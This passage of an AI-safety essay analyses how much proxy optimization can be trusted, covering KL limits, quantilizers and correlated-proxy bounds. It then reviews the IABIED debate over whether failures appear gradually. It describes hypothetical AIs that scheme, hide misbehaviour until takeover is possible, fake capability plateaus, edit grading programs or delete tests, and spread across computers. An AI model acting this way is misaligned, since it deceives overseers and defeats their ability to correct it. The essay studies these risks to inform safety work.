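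Developers can impose strong concavity by adding a penalty for leaving a tested solution. The curvature of the two-peak score is at most 4, so subtracting 2.5(x + 1)² lowers it to −1 or less everywhere. The optimizer then stays near x = −1. At t = 1, it picks x = −0.92, which scores 1.06 on the original proxy, two points below the available 3.06. The penalty causes this loss even if the distant peak is harmless.

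### Limits on the KL divergence

A KL limit restricts probabilities instead of distances. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible true values. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the probability of any group of solutions can change by at most √(KL/2). As a result, the average true value changes by at most

R × √(KL/2)

At 2 nats this equals the whole range, so the bound is useless from there on. Best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20.

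| n | KL divergence (nats) | Limit from the formula | Largest change best-of-n can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 31% of R | 25% of R |
| 4 | 0.64 | 56% of R | 47% of R |
| 10 | 1.40 | 84% of R | 70% of R |
| 20 | 2.05 | None | 81% of R |

The last column is exact for continuous scores, so a sharper inequality would help only a little. To guarantee that average true value falls by no more than 1% of R, the developer has to stay within 0.0002 nats, which also limits any improvement to 1% of R.

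Clean samples make a KL limit more useful. After 10,000 of them, the 95% limit on p is 0.03%. A system within 1 nat of the tested distribution can raise a basin from p to at most the q that satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1

which is about 18%. Pinsker's inequality alone would allow about 71%. But a hundred times as many clean samples only lower the 18% to about 10.5%.

Best-of-6 also uses almost 1 nat, but it can raise the same basin's probability to only 0.18%, because it shifts probability across the whole ranking. A training process could in principle use the entire nat to make one rare basin more likely.

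### Heavy-tailed proxy error

Raising the probability of a rare group of solutions from p to a small value q adds only about q·ln(q/p) nats to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make a KL penalty ineffective when the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x.

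Suppose the proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base distribution. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the probability of this group to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base distribution. One output in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, and raising the probability of that group to 0.001% also adds at least 10 points but produces a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By favoring even rarer, higher-scoring outputs, an optimizer can reach any average score within any KL limit above zero. If the probability fell as exp(−x) instead, adding 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

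In both heavy-tailed cases, at least 99% of the outputs come from the original distribution. If true value has a light tail, its average approaches the base model's level as the KL divergence shrinks to zero, however high the proxy score climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that an enormous proxy score brings no improvement. But harm can also have a heavy tail, and then R in the formula above is infinite. The same theorem, applied to harm, shows that a tiny KL divergence can allow unlimited expected harm.

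The theorem proves that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how it searches. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy errs only on solutions with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors are normal, with twice the standard deviation of true value, and average zero at every true value. Yet almost every solution with a very high proxy score comes from this mediocre band. The average true value approaches 1, the top of the band, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the band a higher true value still makes a high total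 more likely.)

Tests of two reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although one test with random text was ambiguous. Another test searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A language model that used the highest-scoring input found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from its starting point, and its average score would rise by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and 16,000 samples reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000.

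Gao and colleagues still saw true value fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and true value aren't independent, so light-tailed errors alone give little reassurance.

Capping the proxy score removes the heavy tail, but the cap can introduce a new error. Profits from trading stocks, for instance, really are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward would treat all losses past the cap as equally bad.

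### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* ranks the solutions in a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This directly limits how much more likely any solution can become than it was under the base distribution. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

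With q = 0.1, no solution becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most ten times what it was. In general the limit is 1/q, and it holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Best-of-10 has the same limit, but its average pick is at the 91st percentile of proxy scores, while the quantilizer's is at the 95th. No method with this limit reaches a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer.

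Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of true value. Suppose true value equals the proxy score minus a hidden cost that is never negative, and let k be an upper limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Then

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q

This formula can guide the choice of q. Suppose the only hidden loss is a failure that lowers the true value by 100 points. After 15,000 samples without this failure, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 0.0002, so k is 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer's average score is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed true value is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. This guarantee is highest at q = 0.2, where it equals 0.80. It is 0.48 for copying the base distribution (q = 1) and −1.0 for q = 0.01.

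The guarantee gets worse if the proxy can also underestimate true value, because valuable solutions with low proxy scores can make the base distribution look good on average while its high-scoring solutions are terrible. If the proxy underestimates by up to c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c at q = 0.1. If c has no limit, there is no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover strategies that use options with zero base probability, which new equipment or new ideas can make possible.

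The factor compounds with repeated choices, so an agent that makes ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this compounding but requires a base distribution over those plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In all three, an ordinary optimizer gamed the proxy, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only on a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The pinball data came from 380 human games, so the top hundredth contained about four games. A quantilizer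 that has to learn its base distribution from examples may have very few left to learn from when q is small.

### Proxies that correlate with true value

A quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't depend on how good the proxy is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, get a different guarantee by adding that information. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that occur under it. Let G be the optimized policy's gain in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

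(G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the ratio of new to old frequency, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. It penalizes moves into rare basins far more heavily than KL divergence does. Moving entirely into a one-in-a-million basin gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a χ² of about a million.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normal, best-of-10 gains 1.54 standard deviations on the proxy. With r = 0.8, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.37 in true value, and the formula stops guaranteeing any improvement after n = 21. With r = 0.95 the guarantee lasts until n is about 140, and with r = 0.99 until about 1,060. The guarantee ends when the proxy gain becomes too small relative to the distance moved, as in the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues.

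Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by how often they reach each situation and take each action there. Language model developers usually apply their KL penalty only to the choice of action. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot's single reply, but they can differ greatly over many steps. Giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, yet it can move blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

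They tested both kinds of penalty in simulators Pan and colleagues had used. In their version of the insulin task, the proxy prioritized cutting costs, and the true reward measured health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
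|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the χ² penalty did better on all three tasks. But on the COVID task, it recovered little of the improvement from training on the true reward. Each penalty result uses the weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

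The guarantee requires that the base policy have some chance of doing anything the new policy does. The developer also has to know r, which takes some samples of true reward, and estimate the χ² divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate network for that estimate, and errors in it weaken the guarantee in practice.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table sorts the evidence by what it lets us predict when optimization power rises. A bounded extrapolation gives an upper limit on how much can change beyond the tested range, while an interpolation within a basin holds only if the best solution stays in that basin.

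| Evidence | What it supports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same solution at two tested strengths | Interpolation within the basin | Another basin leads in between |
| Curvature around the current solution | Prediction within the basin | A distant basin takes the lead |
| n clean samples, then best-of-m | Bounded extrapolation: harm has probability at most about 3m/n | Samples aren't independent, or checkers miss harm |
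| n clean samples, then unrestricted training | Nothing | – |
| Line fitted to the ten worst queries | Estimate within the same tail, tested up to about 1,000-fold | The worst queries come from a basin outside the fitted tail |
| Strong concavity everywhere | Bounded extrapolation: the solution moves at most L/μ per unit of t | There are several peaks, or the option space changes |
| KL limit, bounded true value | Bounded extrapolation below 2 nats, nothing from there on | The range of true value is unlimited |
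| High proxy score under a KL limit, heavy-tailed error | Nothing about improvement in true value | – |
| Quantilizer | Bounded extrapolation: expected harm grows at most 1/q times | The agent uses options outside the base distribution, or compounds many choices |
| Proxy with known correlation r | Bounded extrapolation: a guaranteed gain while G exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²) | The policy does things the base policy never does |

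## Whether failures will come gradually enough to be caught

Developers who can't predict a switch may still be able to react to the first ones, if those do little damage. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, that a main reason for his optimism was that he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct problems as they appeared. He very roughly estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

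The gradualist reply is that smaller failures with the same underlying cause will come before any catastrophic one, and that people will notice them, understand the cause and remove it. This could happen even if each system switches suddenly, as long as people survive the early switches and can learn something from them about the later ones.

The dispute intensified in 2025 when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity gets only one real attempt. Several reviewers who also worry about AI replied that there would be many attempts.

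Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that continuous progress gives developers more than one shot, even if it is fairly fast. She points out that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none. In a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how people could first align an AI slightly weaker than themselves (get it to pursue the goals they intend), then work with that AI to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander objects that the book's takeover story depends on an invented technique that makes one AI flip from safe to dangerous. He finds it more natural to expect many competing AIs that improve over years.

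Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gives a more detailed version in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the discussion below it. He pictures a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and each already in use. He assumes that the length of the tasks models can complete quadruples every year. With a new model every three months, each would handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the last one could. He expects any tendency to pursue hidden goals to change in small steps too, so people would see it long before a model could take over the world.

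He also doubts that a model could hide such a tendency perfectly while it still makes mistakes at everything else. Many copies run at once, and any of them might slip. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1% chance of revealing the tendency, the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.996%. But copies of one model have the same training and may all hide equally well, so the true chance could be much lower. If things end badly, Barak expects people to have had "many shots and missed them all".

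### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require sudden progress. *Contra Collier on IABIED* also argues that the book's core case holds without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The case depends on the difference between an earlier period, when no AI can kill everyone or prevent people from changing its goals, and a later one, when an AI that tried would succeed. Developers can run experiments only in the earlier period, because a failed experiment in the later one would leave nobody to learn from it.

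The book's online notes, which a commenter copied into the discussion of Barak's post, compare this with testing whether a coworker named Bob would make a good dictator. If you first made him mock dictator of a town, the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behavior there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. The real job would give Bob more options. He could not have seized the country during the test, so his choices there could not show how highly he ranked doing so.

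Barak answers that there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns and move up to running a town and then a province. He thinks it is possible but very unlikely that all of them would seem helpful until one could seize the world.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that a world in which mistakes are fatal differs from one in which they aren't, but says the two may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he adds that fairly powerful AI may be around for a while before superintelligence, and that researchers will by then have much more experience of AIs doing harmful things nobody intended. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk and faults the book for hardly discussing it.

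Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. It helped that NASA's engineers knew the physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test parts on Earth, but nobody had reproduced the 11 months without gravity.

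Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had earlier accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. One is that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano, as quoted in the collection of reviews, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay replies that what matters is whether people can learn enough, and that Yudkowsky never denied they could learn something.

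That makes the dispute a matter of degree. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, writes in the same discussion that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can change that probability substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky has never properly explained why such work would help so little. The Mars Observer shows that extensive preparation can fall short, but it doesn't show how much preparation carries over from one AI to the next.

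Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats both "first" and "critical" in the phrase "first critical try" as matters of degree. A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything tested before, and it is critical if failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests can make a try less of a first, and monitoring or backup systems can make it less critical. He expects several such tries during a rapid period of AI progress. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 56%.

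### An AI that waits for its chance

The gap matters most if an AI understands it and behaves well until it can win. A comment under Barak's post gives an example. An AI thinks its chance of a successful takeover is growing by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the chance reaches 23%. It does nothing wrong for 22 days. If developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it tries on day 18 instead, when the real chance is 18%.

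This is the two-plan example again, with cooperation as plan A and takeover as plan B. The switch to takeover is not necessarily fatal, because an attempt with an 18% chance of success would probably fail and give developers a real case to study.

How late the attempt comes depends on what the AI loses by waiting. Suppose it cares only about taking over itself, and each day there is a probability h that developers replace it. Let p be its chance of success today. If it waits one more day, its prospects become (1 − h)(p + 0.01), which is better than p as long as

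p < 0.01 × (1 − h)/h

With a 5% daily chance of replacement, the AI tries when its chance of success reaches 19%. With a 2% daily chance, it waits until its chance of success reaches 49%, and with a 1% daily chance, 99%. Frequent replacement therefore makes early, failed attempts more likely, which supports the gradualists.

But an AI that would be just as happy for its successor to take over loses nothing when developers replace it, so it can keep waiting. Barak finds it implausible that a model would identify with later models in this way. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, asks him to consider the case where scheming AIs, which pretend to go along with their developers while pursuing other goals, are allied. Suppose they can reliably hide their scheming above capability level X, and takeover becomes possible at a much higher level Y. Developers can then study only schemers below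 X, but their methods must work up to Y.

If X were the ability to do a week's work and Y the ability to do a year's, and the length of task AIs could do quadrupled every year, developers would see no scheming for almost three years. Studying schemers just below X wouldn't help much either, because when a fix made their scheming disappear from the tests, developers couldn't tell whether it had removed the scheming or made it slightly harder to see. Greenblatt suggests creating schemers whose goals conflict, since they would have more reason to take risks or accept deals. He thinks people will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but that it could easily go badly.

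### Continuity of capability, behavior and consequences

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) traces many disagreements about AI safety to whether people expect sudden jumps or change that is continuous, even if steep. If change is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers who test for deception throughout training can then notice the trend and slow down or stop. Kulveit says that one variable can change continuously while another jumps, although people tend to assume that both are continuous or neither is. He also says that continuity doesn't make AI safe.

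When trying to catch failures, it helps to consider separately what a system can do, what it chooses to do and how much harm results. In the takeover example, capability grows smoothly but behavior jumps. A jump in behavior can do little harm. For example, a coding agent might suddenly switch from fixing a bug to deleting the test that detects it, but the developer can restore the test from a backup.

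Harm can jump even when behavior changes smoothly. A commenter under Barak's post compares AI takeover to growth at a rate r, which dies out if r is below 1 and continues forever if r is above 1. Suppose a rogue AI breaks into one computer, and each computer it controls lets it break into r more on average. If r is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − r) computers, which is 2 when r = 0.5, 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99. If r is above 1, the outbreak can spread until it runs out of computers. Larger outbreaks as r approached 1 would warn developers, but a developer whose models went straight from r = 0.8 to r = 1.1 would have seen only outbreaks averaging about five computers.

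Progress can also be continuous but too fast for developers to catch failures. A commenter on Kulveit's post imagines a new training method that takes an AI from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replies that developers could still stop partway if they had good enough oversight. Another commenter worries that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level to avoid being stopped.

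Whether developers see warning signs therefore depends on how much changes between checks. In the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company suddenly runs its AI on far more chips than before. Shlegeris thinks real engineers would increase the number gradually for practical reasons. A commenter on his review supposes that they go from 20,000 chips to 200,000, and that bad behavior starts at 40,000. The AI might misbehave visibly at 40,000 chips but be able to hide it by 200,000, so the engineers would skip the stage when they could have noticed.

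Suppose bad behavior is visible over a range of chip counts whose top is w times its bottom, and developers multiply the number of chips by s at each step. If the range could start anywhere relative to the steps, the chance that at least one step lands in it is ln w/ln s, or 100% if w is at least s. For a range from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, w is 2.5, so tenfold steps have a 40% chance of landing in it and doublings always do. If the top of the range is 20% above the bottom, even doublings have only a 26% chance. The commenter's question of whether doubling is cautious enough has no general answer, because nobody knows the width of the range in advance.

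### A thousand tasks with different thresholds

The gradualists have a good statistical argument that doesn't require any single behavior to change gradually. Suppose an AI does 1,000 kinds of task. On each one, it switches from an honest solution to a harmful one at some threshold of training compute. Every switch is a complete jump, but the thresholds are spread evenly over ten doublings of compute.

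Each doubling then adds about 100 failures, so the share of failed tasks rises steadily from 0 to 100%. Someone who checks only 20 randomly chosen tasks after the first doubling has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure, nine doublings before every task fails.

These warnings would usually come before a catastrophe. If one of the 1,000 failures is irreversible, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, about 500 others come before it on average. There is only a 1% chance that fewer than ten do. If ten are irreversible, an average of 90 survivable failures come before the first of them, and the chance that fewer than ten do rises to about 10%.

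In practice the order won't be random. People will probably trust AI with emails before power grids, which makes survivable failures more likely to come first. But failures with emails may be weaker evidence of what the AI would do with a power grid.

The argument depends on the thresholds being well spread out. If all 1,000 lay within 10% of each other, a developer who doubled compute between tests would have an 86% chance of seeing no failures in one test and all 1,000 in the next.

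Thresholds can coincide when one new option works on many tasks. Suppose that halfway through the first doubling, when 50 of the 1,000 tasks have failed, the AI becomes able to edit a grading program used for 80% of the remaining 950. Editing the program earns a higher score than honest work, so another 760 tasks fail at once, and the share of failures rises from 5% to 81%. A shared option would cause the kind of sudden shift that Pan and colleagues found within single tasks, but across hundreds of them.

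Takeover may be an option of this kind. An AI that controls its own grading, computers and developers can score highly on almost any task, so takeover could become the best option for nearly all tasks within a narrow range of capability. In terms of thresholds, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about before and after is that the failures they fear most would depend on this one option, which no earlier system had.

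Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event. It would require several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, and AIs will probably acquire them at different times. Each ability could then cause visible harm before an AI had them all. The argument holds for careless or impatient AIs, but an AI that can wait has a reason not to use any of these abilities until it has enough of them to take over.

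### What patching leaves behind

Early failures help only if people learn the right thing from them. Collier's example of a failure that was successfully fixed is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023. Collier notes that such open hostility had become extremely rare in ChatGPT by 2025, when it had 700 million weekly users. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods that worked on Sydney may not work on much more capable systems.

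Suppose that in the 1,000-task example, developers deal with the 100 failures from the first doubling before they continue. The number of failures in the other nine doublings depends on how the causes are distributed and on whether the developers remove those causes or only the failures themselves.

| Causes | What developers fix | Failures still to come |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cause for each failure | The causes found so far | 900 |
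| Ten causes, each with failures at all levels of compute | Only the tasks that failed | 900 |
| Ten causes, each with failures at all levels of compute | The causes found so far | 0 |
| Ten causes, each confined to one doubling | The causes found so far | 900 |

The third row gives zero because the first 100 failures almost certainly include examples of all ten causes. This is what gradualists hope for. In the second row, developers have the same evidence but patch one task at a time, which commenters in the debate with Barak accuse companies of doing. In the last row, developers do everything right but still learn nothing about the next doubling, because its failures have a different cause.

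Right after the fixes, retesting at the same level of compute reveals no failures in any of the four cases. The next doubling of compute is more informative because it brings 100 new failures in three of the cases and none in the fourth. Barak similarly says researchers can learn by studying which alignment methods keep working as models grow.

A long run without failures is good evidence that fixes removed the old causes, but it can't rule out a cause that needs more capability to appear. Suppose nine of the causes produce failures throughout the first nine doublings, and the tenth produces them only in the tenth doubling. If developers remove the first nine causes after the first doubling, they will see no failures in the next eight doublings, then 100 in the tenth.

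Patching one task at a time also leaves the remaining failures at higher levels of optimization power, where they may be hardest to undo. After eight doublings, 800 of the 1,000 tasks have patches and the other 200 have yet to reach their thresholds. Without patches, the AI would by then be failing 80% of its tasks, and few people would want to use it. The patches make it useful enough that developers can keep scaling it up.

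Patches can also hide failures. A coauthor on one of Barak's scheming papers tells him that as models get better at recognizing tests and receive more safety training, the observed rate of misbehavior will probably fall to zero and look like progress. Companies also have commercial reasons to train against the behavior they see without fixing its cause. If training removes 80 of 100 flaws and teaches the model to hide the other 20, testers will find none. Barak agrees that hidden scheming is among the harder things to study, but he still expects current models to yield useful insights, even if one insight is that the problem gets worse with scale.

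A patch can even disable the means of making further patches. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the code that pointed its antenna. As Yudkowsky recounts, the lander could no longer receive updates, and the engineers lost contact with it. An AI that resists changes to its goals would cause the same difficulty.

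Preventing later failures therefore depends mainly on whether early failures have the same causes and whether developers remove those causes. How suddenly progress comes affects how much time developers have, but it doesn't determine either of these. People who think takeover would come from the same bad incentives that make current models cheat can expect today's work to help, while those who think it would come from reasoning that appears only when an AI can take over successfully will expect much less from that work.

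### Warning signs and high estimates of risk

Someone can expect many warnings and still think disaster is likely. Barak himself doesn't expect people to succeed by default. He thinks harms may keep growing without anyone dealing with them properly, and that this could end in a very large catastrophe.

A warning helps only if people notice the failure, find its cause, and are willing to delay a profitable release to remove it. Suppose they notice 90% of failures, find the cause of 70% of those, and accept the delay for half of the rest. Only about 32% of failures then get fixed. Kokotajlo says that in several of his group's war games, AIs told the heads of their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next models and needed to slow down. The players running the companies overruled them for fear of losing the race. He expects progress to be fairly continuous, but tentatively puts the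 chance of failure under companies' current plans at 80% or 90%.

Others who expect gradual progress give lower figures. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and MIRI's estimate at around 95% to 99%. MacAskill says in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he is arguing against near-certain ruin, not against a 10% chance of it. The gradualist reply can therefore weaken confidence that disaster is inevitable without showing that the risk is small.

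Christiano, who argued for continuous progress in 2018, was fairly optimistic a year later. According to *Why AI risk might be solved*, he thought that a concerted effort could reduce the risk to 5%, and that he would be most likely to change his mind because of new evidence from more powerful systems, such as an AI turning on people without causing a catastrophe.
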